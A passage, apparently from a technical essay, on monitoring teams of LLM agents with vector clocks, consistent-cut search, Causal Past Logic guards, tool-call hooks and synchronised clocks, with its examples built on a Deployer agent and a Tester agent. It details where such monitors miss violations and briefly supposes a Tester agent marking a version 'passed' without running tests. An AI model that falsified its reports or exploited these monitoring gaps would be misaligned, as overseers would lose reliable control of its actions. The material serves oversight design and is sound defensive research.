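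Finding that a property possibly held is still a useful warning. According to Cooper and Marzullo, if the property describes an erroneous state, this finding "almost certainly indicates a bug", even if the state did not occur in this run. The messages did not prevent the state, so it could occur in another run with different delays. I expect this argument to be somewhat weaker for LLM agents, which might take different steps if the delays changed.

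The warning still shows that nothing made the Deployer wait until the Tester had finished. A rule that no deployment may start until the Tester reports the end of all its checks would fix this.

A property "definitely" held if every path has at least one moment when it was true. That is far weaker than the rule, which requires a reviewer to be on duty at every moment. To show that a property held throughout, the monitor has to search for its opposite and find that it is true in no consistent cut. Sen and Garg, in *Detecting Temporal Logic Predicates on the Happened-Before Model*, call a property that is true in every consistent cut "invariant".

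Both questions are about the past, but Cooper and Marzullo also describe a way to detect that a property holds now. An agent about to take a step that could make the property false first notifies the monitor and waits until the monitor has caught up with the other agents. This takes little computation, but the waiting can change what the agents do, for instance if one of them times out waiting for a reply.

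### The cost of checking every cut

With n agents that have k local states each, there can be up to k^n consistent cuts, or 10^20 for ten agents with 100 states each. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) note in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods* that the worst case can occur when there is little communication, because messages rule out combinations of local states. Teams whose agents mostly work alone therefore take the most computation to check.

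Ignoring events that cannot affect the property reduces the number of cuts. Marzullo and Neiger do this in *Detection of Global State Predicates* (1991) with vector clocks that count only the relevant events. For the three properties above, these are the pass, the failure and the deployment, which leave 5 cuts instead of 14. Marzullo and Neiger also use roughly synchronised clocks to exclude some combinations. Stoller and colleagues avoid exploring many orderings that lead to the same result, which made the search for "possibly" over 700 times as fast in one example and over 70 times as fast in another.

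No such improvement is likely to make every rule quick to check. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, proved that deciding whether a property possibly held is NP-complete. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem always runs in time polynomial in the size of the input.

In *Intractability Results in Predicate Detection*, Kashyap and Garg show why it is hard to decide whether an arbitrary logical formula possibly held. They give each variable in the formula to a separate agent, which starts with the variable false, makes it true in a single step, and sends no messages. Every combination of true and false is then a consistent cut, so the formula possibly held exactly when some assignment of values makes it true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

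A "possibly" result comes with a cut that anyone can check quickly. Showing that the property could not have held requires showing that it fails at every cut, and in general no short proof of that is known.

Messages can also make a simple rule hard to check. Suppose each of several services has two on-call agents, and the system is unsafe when every service has at least one agent offline. If the agents exchange no messages, one can check each service separately. *Techniques and Applications of Computation Slicing*, by Mittal and Garg, reports that with messages the problem is NP-complete for formulas of this form. Kashyap and Garg show that even recognising whether a rule belongs to an easy class can be NP-hard, so it makes sense to write safety rules in a form already known to be easy to check.

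### Rules that are quick to check

A property is stable if it remains true once it has become true, such as "the Tester has found a failure in version 1, and the Deployer has deployed version 1". If a stable property is true in any cut, it is also true in the full log, the cut where every path ends. A stable property that possibly held therefore also definitely held, and the monitor needs to check only that final cut. In the example, the property definitely held, although the order of the two events is unknown. This check can therefore alert a team that it has deployed a faulty version, even when a rule about ignored warnings gives "unknown".

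The two questions also have the same answer for a property that requires only one of several local conditions to hold, such as "some agent has turned off its own logging". Every path takes each agent through all of its local states, so the monitor can check each agent's log separately.

Conjunctions, which require several local conditions to be true together, are harder. An example is "every reviewer is offline and the Deployer has production access". Garg and Waldecker (1994), in *Detection of weak unstable predicates in distributed programs*, gave an efficient algorithm for finding out whether such a property held possibly:

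1. For each agent, keep only the local states in which its own condition is true.
2. Start with the earliest remaining state of each agent.
3. If one of these states ended before another could begin, according to happened-before, discard the earlier one and move that agent to its next remaining state.
4. Repeat until no state precedes another, which means that the property held possibly, or until some agent has no states left, which means that it did not.

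Tarafdar and Garg's *Debugging in a Distributed World* explains why discarding a state is safe. If a state of the Tester ended before the Deployer's current state began, it also ended before all of the Deployer's later states, so it cannot be part of any cut still to come. For "deployed without a pass", the Tester's condition is true only before b2 and the Deployer's only after c2. Both of the Tester's remaining states ended before c2, so the algorithm discards them and the monitor can give an all-clear.

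With n agents and at most m states each, the algorithm discards at most nm states and compares each new one with n − 1 others. The work grows as n²m, whereas the full search may have to check up to m^n cuts. For 1,000 agents with 1,000 states each, n²m is a billion, which a computer can manage. Garg (2020), in *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection*, adds that when such a property possibly held, there is a single earliest cut in which it is true, and an investigator can start there.

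An alarm requires "definitely", and *Detection of strong unstable predicates in distributed programs* (Garg and Waldecker, 1996) gives a separate algorithm for it. Suppose each agent's condition is true for one interval. The algorithm then needs to check whether the start of every interval happened before the end of every other. If so, all the intervals begin before any of them ends on every path, so all the conditions are true at some moment.

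One can rewrite any combination of local conditions with "and", "or" and "not" as a list of conjunctions and check whether each one possibly held, but the list can be very long. For the on-call rule with 20 services, it has 2^20 entries, about a million. The method fails for "definitely". In the example, neither "failure found, not yet deployed" nor "deployed, failure not yet found" definitely held, but the combined condition that joins them with "or" did, because one of the two events had to come first.

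Parallel tool calls cause a related problem because they can leave the events within a process only partly ordered. Tarafdar and Garg report that checking conjunctions is then NP-complete. Treating each call as its own process restores the order within processes, but a condition such as "one of the Deployer's calls is writing to the database" then becomes an "or" over several processes. A few parallel calls are harmless, but many agents with many calls each can produce too many conjunctions to check.

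Slicing can help when only part of a rule is easy to check. The slice of a run for a property is a smaller structure that contains every consistent cut with the property and as few others as possible. Mittal and Garg show that the slice contains no other cuts exactly when the property is regular, meaning that the union and intersection of any two cuts with the property also have it. Conjunctions of local conditions are regular, and so is "every request has received an acknowledgement". Their algorithm computes the slice for a regular property in O(n²E) time for n agents and E events.

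Suppose the unsafe state is that the agents' plans contradict each other while a version with a known failure awaits deployment. Comparing plans may take an expensive model call, but the rest of the condition is a conjunction. In the example, a monitor could slice on "failure found, not yet deployed" and compare the plans in 4 cuts instead of 14. In an example by Mittal and Garg with three processes, slicing reduced the number of cuts from 28 to 6. If the slice is empty, the monitor can rule out the unsafe state, because slicing never removes a cut that has the property.

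Mittal, Sen and Garg, in *Solving Computation Slicing Using Predicate Detection*, prove that computing a slice is as hard as detecting the property, up to a factor of about the number of agents times the number of events, so slicing doesn't make a hard property easy to detect. It saves work when the monitor slices on the easy part of the property first. They also give an algorithm for regular properties that updates the slice as events arrive, so a monitor can use it during a run. With n agents, each update takes on the order of n² time on average.

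### A limit on spending

A limit on the agents' total spending fits these classes less neatly, because no single agent's state shows whether the team has exceeded it. If the limit applies to money already spent and there are no refunds, the total can only rise, so "over the limit" is a stable property and the monitor only has to add up the amounts in the full log.

The rule takes more care to check if it limits how much the agents may have reserved at one time. Suppose the limit is $100. The Tester reserves $60 of computing time at b4 and releases it at b5, and the Deployer reserves $60 at c1 and releases it at c2. The total is $120 in only one consistent cut, (2,4,1). Some paths avoid this cut, so the team was possibly but not definitely over the limit.

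Adding up each agent's highest reservation would also give $120 here, but this method can raise false alarms. If the Tester instead held its $60 from b1 until b3, the sum would still be $120, but no consistent cut would have a total above $60, because the Deployer makes its reservation only after receiving the message sent at b3. The method is reliable only when the sum is no more than the limit, in which case the team never exceeded the limit.

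Tomlinson and Garg (1994), in *Monitoring Functions on Global States of Distributed Programs*, gave algorithms for deciding whether a sum exceeded a limit in some global state. If each event's weight is the change it makes to the sum, the monitor needs to find the consistent cut with the largest total weight, where including an event means including its whole causal past. *Detection of Summative Global Predicates* describes how to turn several problems of this kind into the problem of finding the maximum flow through a network of channels with limited capacity, for which there are efficient algorithms.

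Checking whether a sum was ever exactly equal to some amount can be much harder. *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* proves that this is NP-complete if a single step can change an agent's value by any amount, but gives an algorithm for changes of at most one. In that case the total cannot skip a whole number when going from one cut to another, so the monitor only needs to find the lowest and highest totals. It could therefore check whether a vote among agents was ever tied, as long as each step changes the count by at most one. A rule that budgets must always add up to $1,000 is also easier to check, because a violation is a total above or below $1,000, and the monitor can check for each separately.

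## What an agent could have known when it acted

Searching the consistent cuts can take a lot of computation and still end in "unknown", because the search covers all the agents at once. Whether the Deployer ignored a warning depends only on the causal past of the deployment, c2. The messages determine that past completely, and the stamp of c2 showed that it does not include the failure, b4. Checking this requires no search, and the Deployer's harness can do it before the deployment.

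### Rules that belong to one process

Sen, Vardhan and colleagues (2004) introduced PT-DTL, a logic for such rules, in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*. It is a variant of past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier moments of a run, as in "a pass has occurred, and no failure since". Each PT-DTL formula belongs to one process, and its truth depends only on the part of the run that this process is aware of. The formula can still refer to a value in another process's local state or to a condition that held there. To evaluate the formula, each process maintains a "Knowledge Vector" containing the information it has about the parts of other processes' states that can affect the formula.

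The usual alternative is to send all records to one central monitor. Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez compare the two arrangements in their survey *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems* (2018). A central monitor has simpler logic, so it is less likely to contain errors. But every process has to send it records, including any private data in them, and the monitor is a single point of attack. Local monitors can need less communication and expose less data, but they add computation to the processes they watch and are harder to set up, because someone has to split the rule among them. A rule about what one process knew needs little splitting, because that process can evaluate the whole formula.

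### Causal Past Logic

Bollig brings this approach to LLM agents. In Causal Past Logic (CPL), formulas serve as guards, which are conditions on the workflow's branches and loops. One agent owns each guard and evaluates it when the workflow reaches that branch or loop. If the guard is false, the workflow can block a merge, request another test run or escalate to someone else. A CPL guard therefore determines how a run continues, whereas the monitors of Sen and colleagues check a run for violations.

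Each event has a set of values attached to it, which are the agent's variables just after the event, such as the version it is working on. A formula is true or false at an event. Simple comparisons of variables can be combined with "and", "or", "not" and these operators:

| Operator | Meaning at the current event |
|---|---|
| previous φ | φ was true at the same agent's previous event |
| φ since ψ | ψ was true at this event or an earlier one of the same agent, and φ has been true at every event after that one, up to now |
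| @A(φ) | φ is true at the latest event of agent A in the current causal past |
| @A.x | the value of variable x at that same event of A, for use in comparisons |

"Previous" and "since" stay within one agent's sequence of events, while the two @ operators move to another agent. Agent A has at most one latest visible event, because its events are in sequence. If A is the agent evaluating the formula, that event is the current one.

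In Bollig's code-review case, the agent that merges patches may do so only if the tests have passed with no later visible failure, a security scan has cleared the patch with no later visible critical issue, and both results are for the patch now under consideration. For the Deployer, who waits only for the Tester, a guard of this kind has two parts:

- `@Tester.version = version`
- `@Tester((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)`

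The first part compares one of the Tester's variables with one of the Deployer's, which is why the logic needs @A.x as well as @A(φ). Inside @Tester(...), "status" means the Tester's own status, which the Tester resets to "pending" when it starts on a new version.

Such a guard is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose the second part excluded only "failed". The Tester passes version 1, starts on version 2 and sends the Deployer a message to say so. The Tester's version is now 2, its status is not "failed", and there is a pass in its past, so the guard would let the Deployer put version 2 into service before any test of it had finished. With only three possible statuses, the corrected condition amounts to "status = passed". "Since" becomes useful when there are more statuses, for instance if the Tester changes its status to "running extra checks" after a pass.

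In CPL, a comparison is false if any value in it is undefined, and @Tester(φ) is false if the Deployer's causal past contains no event of the Tester. The guard above is therefore false until the Deployer has heard from the Tester, directly or through others. But "not @Tester(status = failed)" is true during that time, so a guard that only excludes a visible failure would let the Deployer go ahead without having heard from the Tester.

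The operators can also be nested, which helps assign responsibility. Suppose the Coder later hears from both the Tester and the Deployer, and the latest Deployer event visible to the Coder is still the deployment. Then both `@Tester(status = failed)` and `@Deployer(@Tester(status = passed))` are true. The first formula describes the latest Tester status visible to the Coder, and the second describes the latest Tester status that was visible to the Deployer when it deployed.

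### How the monitor computes a guard

In Bollig's design, each agent's part of the software keeps a vector clock and two tables, and there is no central monitor. The first table holds the truth value of every guard formula and subformula at the latest visible event of each agent. The second holds the values of the variables that guards read from other agents. Every message carries the sender's clock and both tables along with its ordinary content, so monitoring makes messages longer but adds no extra ones.

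At each event, the software does the following:

1. If the event is a receive, compare the message's clock with the agent's own, entry by entry. Wherever the message has the higher count for some agent, copy that agent's rows from the message's tables. Then merge the clocks.
2. Set aside the truth values from the agent's own previous event.
3. Add one to the agent's own count and update its variables.
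4. Work out every formula at the new event, starting with the smallest parts, and store the results in the agent's own row.
5. If the event is a send, attach the clock and the tables to the message.

"Since" looks as if it required the agent's whole history, but one stored truth value is enough. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous event. For the Tester, the second part of the guard develops like this:

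| Event | Status | Neither failed nor pending | "Since" condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | pending | false | false |
| b2 | passed | true | true |
| b3 | passed | true | true |
| b4 | failed | false | false |
| b5 | failed | false | false |

The message sent at b3 carries the clock [2,3,0], the version number 1 and the value "true" for the "since" condition. When it arrives at c1, the Deployer's count for the Tester is 0, so the software copies the Tester's row. At c2 it compares the two version numbers, reads the stored "true" and allows the deployment. (In Bollig's framework, the choice is an event of its own just before the action; here c2 stands for both.)

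When the failure notice arrives, its Tester count is 5 and the Deployer's is 3, so the software replaces the row and the guard becomes false. The result would be the same if the notice arrived before the pass, because the pass's count of 3 would be lower than the stored 5 and the software would keep the newer row. A monitor that used whichever message arrived last would get this second case wrong.

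Information also travels through intermediaries. If the Tester had told the Coder about the failure and the Coder had then written to the Deployer about something else, the tables in that message would carry the failed status and the guard would block the deployment, even though the Deployer's model might never have read about the failure. "Visible" in CPL therefore means available to the software that evaluates the guard. The model may not have used the information or even had it in its context.

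### The proof and its limits

Bollig proves that right after any event, the value the monitor has stored for a formula is "true" if and only if the formula is true at that event.

The tables can be proved correct by induction over the events, taken in any order that respects happened-before. At an event that is not a receive, the only newly visible event is the event itself, so the rows for other agents don't change. At a receive, the higher count for each other agent belongs to that agent's latest visible event, as in the proof for vector clocks, and the software keeps the row with that count.

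The remaining case is the agent's own row. A simple comparison is correct because the variables it reads are correct. For "previous" and "since", the software uses the values it saved from the preceding event, and for @A(φ) it reads a row that the first half of the proof showed to be correct. Larger formulas are then correct because their parts are.

A computer has checked this argument. Bollig wrote the definitions of runs and formulas, the evaluation procedure, the merging of tables and the correctness theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, with no unproved steps and no added axioms. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude helped with the formalisation, but Lean checks every step of the proof regardless of who wrote it. A person still has to check that the definitions describe the intended system.

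The theorem covers the algorithm, not the Python prototype, so a programming error could still produce a wrong guard value. It also applies to one run at a time. A separate property ensures that all agents follow the same branch once the owner has chosen, and it comes from the way ZipperGen derives each agent's part from the common workflow. The theorem takes the values of the variables as given, so if the Tester sets its status to "passed" without having run the tests, the monitor will relay that value.

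### What it costs to run

For the code-review guard, Bollig measured about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds of computation per event and 1.2 kilobytes per message. As with merging vectors, the time hardly matters for LLM agents, but message size could. The tables have a row for every agent, and with 32 agents a message grew to 17 kilobytes. A rough proportional extrapolation gives around 530 kilobytes per message for a team of 1,000. Guards that name more agents would make messages larger still, because each row gets longer. This data doesn't have to take up space in the model's context, since only the harness reads it.

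The counters in the clocks have no upper limit either. Bollig points to earlier results showing that a monitor with a fixed amount of memory cannot, in general, track latest values exactly. In practice, the length of the run limits how large the counters get.

Someone also has to write the guards, and Bollig reports six runs in which a coding agent, Codex, did so. Six runs are too few to show how often an agent would translate a policy correctly, and Bollig leaves generating guards from natural-language specifications and testing on more workflows to future work. The correctness theorem doesn't cover mistakes in writing the guards. If a guard leaves out the comparison of versions, the monitor will correctly evaluate a rule that differs from the intended policy.

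### A justified decision and a safe outcome

The guard allows the deployment at c2. If b4 came before c2 in time, the monitor, which Bollig has proved correct, has let the Deployer deploy a version in which the Tester had already found a failure.

The Deployer had no better rule available, which supports this verdict. In another possible run, the Tester stops after b3 and never finds a failure. The Deployer's causal past at c2 contains the same events in that run as in the actual one. Any guard that depends only on that past must give the same answer in both runs, so it either allows a bad deployment in the actual run or blocks a good one in the other.

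The narrower question also has a firmer answer, because later messages and late records cannot change the causal past of c2. As long as the premises of the vector clocks hold, the monitor can always return "kept" or "broken" for the rule "deploy only with a visible pass and no later visible failure", never "unknown". The answer also doesn't depend on records reaching a central log. Even if the failure notice is lost altogether, the guard's verdict that the Deployer could not have known about the failure is still correct.

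The objection is that the Deployer's reasonable conduct does not help the people who use version 1. If the guard "the Deployer saw a pass and no later failure" is true, the Deployer followed a rule about its own information. For the rule "never deploy a version in which the Tester has found a failure", the messages alone give "unknown", as they did without the guard. Someone who takes the guard's "true" to mean that this second rule was followed may be wrong.

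An agent can also satisfy a rule about visible information because communication is poor. The slower the Tester's messages are, the longer the Deployer can act on an old pass. A Deployer cut off from the Tester after c1 could go on deploying version 1 for weeks without breaking the rule. The logic has no operator for elapsed time, so the rule applies in the same way whether the latest visible event is a second or a month old. Bollig does allow the basic conditions to use fixed data about an event, so a programmer could require a recent timestamp, but the guard would then depend on how well the machines' clocks agree.

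I think both verdicts are useful, for different purposes. The guard's verdict is right for judging the Deployer and for finding agents that act against warnings they have received, but not for judging the team. If every agent acted properly on what it could see and a faulty version still went into service, the fault probably lies in the workflow's design. Bollig similarly says that CPL does not replace synchronisation, and that a team that wants a stronger policy has to add it to the workflow.

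### Making the relevant facts visible

One way to do that is to have the Deployer ask for a fresh confirmation. Before deploying, it sends the Tester a request with a new number, say 7. The Tester stores the number and replies, and we add a third part to the guard, `@Tester.request = request`. An old pass no longer satisfies the guard, because it comes from a Tester event at which the stored number was not yet 7.

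This confirmation gives a guarantee in real time without any clock. If the Tester found a failure before the Deployer sent the request, the Tester already knew of the failure when the request arrived, so its reply carries the failed status and the guard is false. A failure found after the Tester sends its reply can still be missed, so the confirmation only shortens the gap to the time the reply takes to arrive plus the time the Deployer takes to act on it. It seems sensible to have the harness evaluate the guard immediately before it runs the deployment command, since a model call in between could add many seconds to the gap.

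Querying each reviewer takes two messages and a round trip, and the Deployer has to wait for the slowest reply. If the model has to answer, the request may sit in a queue until the Tester's current step ends. The harness could answer much faster from the stored status, but its answer would omit anything the model had found but not yet recorded. A reviewer that has crashed blocks the deployment until someone intervenes. Letting the deployment go ahead after a timeout would remove the block, but it would also remove the guarantee.

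A stricter scheme would have the Tester, once it has replied, record no new findings until the Deployer reports that it has deployed. The Deployer would then know of every failure recorded before the deployment. But this doesn't help users, because the version is just as faulty if the Tester records the failure a second later. The team could satisfy the rule "never deploy a version in which the Tester has found a failure" by finding failures late, which suggests that the rule states poorly what the team wants.

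If the Deployer waits until the Tester has finished all its checks, the later checks can still stop the deployment. But if the remaining checks take ten minutes, every good version is also delayed by ten minutes. A team could wait only for changes that are hard to undo, and deploy the rest at once, withdrawing a version when the guard becomes false. CPL allows guards on loops as well as branches, so the Deployer could re-evaluate the same guard for as long as the version is in service. In the example, it would withdraw version 1 when the notice from b5 arrived. Users would have the faulty version until then, and actions such as sending an email or deleting data may be impossible to undo.

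Synchronisation can also be limited to the points where it is needed. Graf, Peled and Quinton (2011), in *Monitoring Distributed Systems Using Knowledge*, aim to ensure that whenever a global property is violated, at least one process knows it and can report it. In the example, neither agent knows of the violation at c2 if b4 has already happened, because the Tester doesn't know of the deployment and the Deployer doesn't know of the failure. Their method uses model checking (an exhaustive search of a system's possible states) to work out in advance what each process can know at each point. Where that isn't enough, it adds temporary synchronisations between two or more processes, and it tries to add as few as possible to limit the overhead. The analysis needs a description of the system before the system runs. A workflow that a programmer has written out in full can provide one, but a team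 whose agents decide for themselves whom to contact and when to start new agents generally can't.

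## Order in real time

The rule "no deployment after a failure has been found" is about order in real time. In the example, happened-before does not show whether the rule was broken, because the failure (b4) and the deployment (c2) are concurrent and either may have come first.

### Time without information, information without order

An operation is a step that takes some time, such as a test run or a deployment command. Operation A precedes operation B in real time if A ends before B begins. If neither precedes the other, they overlap.

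One operation can precede another without any information passing between them. Suppose a test run ends at noon with a failure, and the Deployer starts deploying at 12:03 without having heard from the Tester since the earlier pass. The test run came first, but that order can't be inferred from the messages.

Information can also pass between operations that overlap. Suppose the test run takes ten minutes and writes each result to a shared file as it comes in. A deployment command that starts in the fourth minute can read the first few results before the test run ends.

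Neither relation therefore contains the other. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) makes this point for programs that share memory. Vector clocks reproduce the flow of information exactly, so they cannot also reproduce the order in time. For events that take no time, such as a single write to the file, only the first mismatch can occur, because a → b guarantees that a came first.

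### Hooks around an operation

Rodríguez and colleagues study a monitor that observes only the start and end of each operation. It cannot log those exact moments, because handing control to an operation and getting it back are not steps in shared memory. It can only use code called a hook to write a record shortly before or after each one. The monitor reports that operation A preceded operation B if A's end record came before B's start record. Its reports are sound if they are all true, and complete if they include every case where one operation preceded another.

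Which of these it achieves depends on where the hooks are:

- Outside the operation, the hooks write the start record before the operation begins and the end record after it ends. If A's end record came before B's start record, then A had already ended and B had not yet begun. Every report is true.
- Inside the operation, the hooks write the start record after the operation begins and the end record before it ends. If A ended before B began, A's end record came even earlier and B's start record even later, so the monitor reports the precedence. It misses none.
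- On one side only, the hooks write both records early or both late. The delays can vary, so the order of the records guarantees neither property.

In this invented example, times are in milliseconds after noon, and the test run always ends at 100. Outside hooks write its end record at 110, and inside hooks write it at 90. Outside hooks write the deployment's start record 20 milliseconds before the true start, and inside hooks write it 10 milliseconds after.

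| Deployment begins | True order | Outside hooks: end of test, start of deployment | Inside hooks: end of test, start of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | test ended first | 110, 280: correct report | 90, 310: correct report |
| 115 | test ended first | 110, 95: missed | 90, 125: correct report |
| 95 | they overlap | 110, 75: no report, correctly | 90, 105: false report |

Suppose hooks run only before each boundary. In the last row, the start record is at 75, so an end record written at 60 would cause a false report of precedence. In the row above it, the start record is at 95, so an end record written at 98 would hide a true precedence.

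Rodríguez and colleagues prove that no arrangement of hooks is both sound and complete, even if the monitor knows the exact order of all its records. Suppose it has records at 90 and 110, before and after the test ends, and at 95 and 115, before and after the deployment begins. The test may have ended at 100 and the deployment begun at 105, or the other way round. The records are the same in both cases, but the test ended first in only one, so either answer is wrong in one case. Such an overlap can always occur because nothing limits the relative speeds of the processes.

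The theorem is about a monitor that must answer yes or no. A monitor that can also answer "unknown" could use both pairs of hooks. It would raise an alarm if the failed test comes first in the outside records, give an all-clear if the test does not come first in the inside records, and answer "unknown" otherwise. In the table, it would raise an alarm in the first row and answer "unknown" in the other two. A deployment that began at 60 would get an all-clear, because its inside start record, at 70, is earlier than 90.

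### Logging a tool call

Claude Code's hooks run outside the operation. According to Anthropic, PreToolUse fires before a tool call executes, PostToolUse fires after the call succeeds, and PostToolUseFailure fires if it fails. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that a logger registered only for PostToolUse never records a failed command, a fault that the paper's own logger had when first released. Test commands usually end with an error when a test fails, so such a logger could miss the record that the deployment rule depends on.

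Recording only the start has the opposite fault, because it treats failed actions as completed. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) found that 40 of 3,548 file changes in 45 real coding sessions were requested but never succeeded. An observer that records only start events would show these changes as applied, and would likewise count a failed deployment as a violation.

Outside hooks also miss more when the delay between the record and the operation is long. Suppose PreToolUse writes its record and a person then takes two minutes to approve the deployment. A failure found during those two minutes precedes the deployment, but its record comes after the deployment's start record. The deployment script could cover this case by writing its own record as its first action.

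Tracing tools have the same problem. The conventions of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such tools, represent each tool call as a span, or timed step. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log of such steps, so following a request requires joining several logs. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the choice of boundaries explains why some tracers report false dependencies and others miss real ones.

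The theorem is about processes with shared memory, which limits how far it applies to LLM agents. The guarantees for outside and inside hooks require the monitor's records to have a known order, and separate logs on separate machines do not provide one.

A central counter could show that one tool call ended before another began. Before each call, the harness requests a number and waits for the reply, and after the call it requests another. If the number for the end of the test is lower than the number for the start of the deployment, the test ended first, whatever the machines' clocks show. This works because the requests and replies are messages, which create a happened-before chain from the test through the counter to the deployment. The counter would hardly be a bottleneck. In an experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, 64 threads sharing a single counter took about 700 milliseconds to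 perform 10,000 operations each. But every tool call would have to wait for the network, and the whole team would stop if the counter were unreachable.

In some systems, the event and its record can be the same step. If a version goes into service when one row of a database changes, and the same database holds the test results, the order of changes in the database shows which came first. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that no log can contain the moments of start and end.

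### What monitors without clocks can decide

Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, study monitors made up of several processes that may crash. No process may wait for another, delays have no limit, and the observed service is a black box. They find that such a monitor can decide a property only if the property is "real-time oblivious", meaning that if a run has the property, so does every run obtained by reordering a finite initial part of it while keeping each process's own steps in order.

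The deployment rule is not real-time oblivious. A run in which c2 comes just before b4 satisfies the rule, but swapping the two events breaks it, even though each agent's steps stay in the same order.

The proof considers two runs that differ only in the order of two neighbouring steps by different processes. Each step is local to its process, so the monitor's processes pass through the same states and report the same values in both runs. A monitor that decides the property must therefore accept both runs or reject both. Any permitted reordering consists of finitely many such swaps. Between swaps, the proof may have to move some of the monitor's own computations, but this does not change the run under review. Therefore, if a monitor can decide the property, no permitted reordering changes whether a run satisfies it.

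The result holds for any number of verdicts with any meanings. Adding "unknown" does not make the deployment rule decidable, but it lets the monitor avoid false answers. Being real-time oblivious is also not always enough. Castañeda and Rodríguez give the example of a shared counter that may lag behind but must eventually show the right total. This property is real-time oblivious, but any monitor that flags every incorrect run also flags some correct ones.

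Their setting is harder to monitor than that of Causal Past Logic, where the agents' messages carry the monitor's data, because the monitor gets no such data about what happens inside a black box.

One way around the result is to wrap the service. A process announces each operation in shared memory before performing it. After receiving the response, the process reads all announcements so far and attaches them to the response. The monitor reconstructs a run from these attachments. Both steps are inside the wrapped operation, so the effect is similar to that of inside hooks. No true precedence is lost, but overlapping operations can appear ordered.

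This is enough to catch every violation of linearizability, which requires each operation on a shared object to appear to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end. The monitor may also flag a correct run, but only if the service could have produced an incorrect run that looks the same to every process. For a team of agents, such a flag would be evidence of a flaw in the workflow but would not justify an alarm about the actual run.

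Castañeda and Rodríguez also consider monitors that may object wrongly a finite number of times. This suits properties that only have to hold eventually, but is little use when the monitor must judge a deployment once. Finally, they suggest a third answer, "maybe", which corresponds to "unknown".

### Clocks with a known error

Both impossibility results assume that a step can take any length of time and that the monitor has no reliable clock. Real machines have clocks, and synchronisation keeps their error small. Researchers call a system with a known bound on this error partially synchronous.

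*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) gives each event an interval instead of a single time. An event with timestamp t gets the interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the most its clock can differ from a common time server. One event definitely occurred before another if its interval ends before the other's begins, so their timestamps must be more than 2ε apart. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) instead uses ε for the largest difference between any two clocks, so a gap of more than ε is enough. A monitor that applies this smaller threshold with Stoller's ε can report a false order.

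If ε, in Stoller's sense, is 50 milliseconds and the Tester's machine stamps b4 at 120 milliseconds after noon, the interval for b4 runs from 70 to 170 milliseconds after noon.

- If the stamp of c2 is 20 milliseconds later, its interval runs from 90 to 190. The intervals overlap, so the order is unknown.
- If the stamp of c2 is 3 seconds later, its interval runs from 3,070 to 3,170. The failure came first, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

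Under the other definition of ε, both answers would be the same, but a gap of 70 milliseconds would be enough to order the events. If c2 were instead stamped 3 seconds before b4, the monitor could clear this pair. In the lattice of consistent cuts, knowing that b4 came first removes the one path out of six on which the deployment precedes the failure, so "failure found, not yet deployed" definitely held.

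The alarm does not show that the Deployer knew of the failure. Tekken Valapil and colleagues extend the definition of happened-before so that the clock comparison alone can also establish a → b. This helps a monitor search for unsafe states, but a → b no longer means that a could have influenced b. To judge what the Deployer knew, the monitor still needs the original relation.

Timestamps also show when records were written rather than when operations happened, so hook placement still matters. With outside hooks, a two-minute wait for approval can hide a 3-second gap even if the clocks are perfect.

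Hybrid logical clocks combine clock time with Lamport's counters. Each stamp consists of the highest clock value the agent has seen, on its own machine or in a message, and a counter for events that share this value. Suppose the Tester's clock shows 150 when it sends the pass, and the Deployer's clock shows 110 when the pass arrives. The send gets (150, 0) and the receipt (150, 1), so sorting the log by stamp puts them in the right order. The size of a stamp does not depend on the number of agents. As with Lamport's numbers, though, a smaller stamp does not prove precedence.

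Clocks can also reduce the computation needed to search for unsafe global states. If each agent's events are more than 2ε apart, each of its local states can overlap with at most three of any other agent's. The number of global states to check then grows linearly with the length of the log, although it can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Stoller also gives a fast algorithm for finding combinations of local states that must have overlapped in time. The system passed through these global states, so an investigator can examine one, whereas a "definitely" result need not identify any. The algorithm can miss states that last no longer than the clock error.

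More complex rules need more computation. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) checks rules with time limits across several blockchains, assuming a constant bound on clock skew. A comparable rule for agents would be "withdraw a version within a minute of finding a failure". *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) describes existing exact methods as sound and complete but says large logs can be a problem for them, so it trades some accuracy for speed. Tekken Valapil and colleagues use a fast check to find suspicious parts of a run and then examine those parts with an exact check, which reduces the resources needed for monitoring by 85 to 95%.

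### If the bound is wrong

Stoller reported in 2000 that synchronisation usually kept clocks within a few milliseconds of each other on a local network and within a few tens of milliseconds across the internet. A bound of 50 milliseconds is cautious by that standard, but a verdict is sound only if the bound always holds. If the Deployer's clock is temporarily 4 seconds ahead, a deployment stamped 3 seconds after the failure actually happened about a second before it, and the alarm is false. Stoller's method reduces this risk by letting each event have its own error bound, which standard synchronisation software can supply, so the interval widens when synchronisation is poor.

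*Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) studies monitors that look for states where several local conditions hold at once. A monitor can miss such states if the assumed bound is too small, and it reports states that the real clocks rule out if the bound is too large. A monitor that uses only happened-before in effect assumes an unlimited bound.

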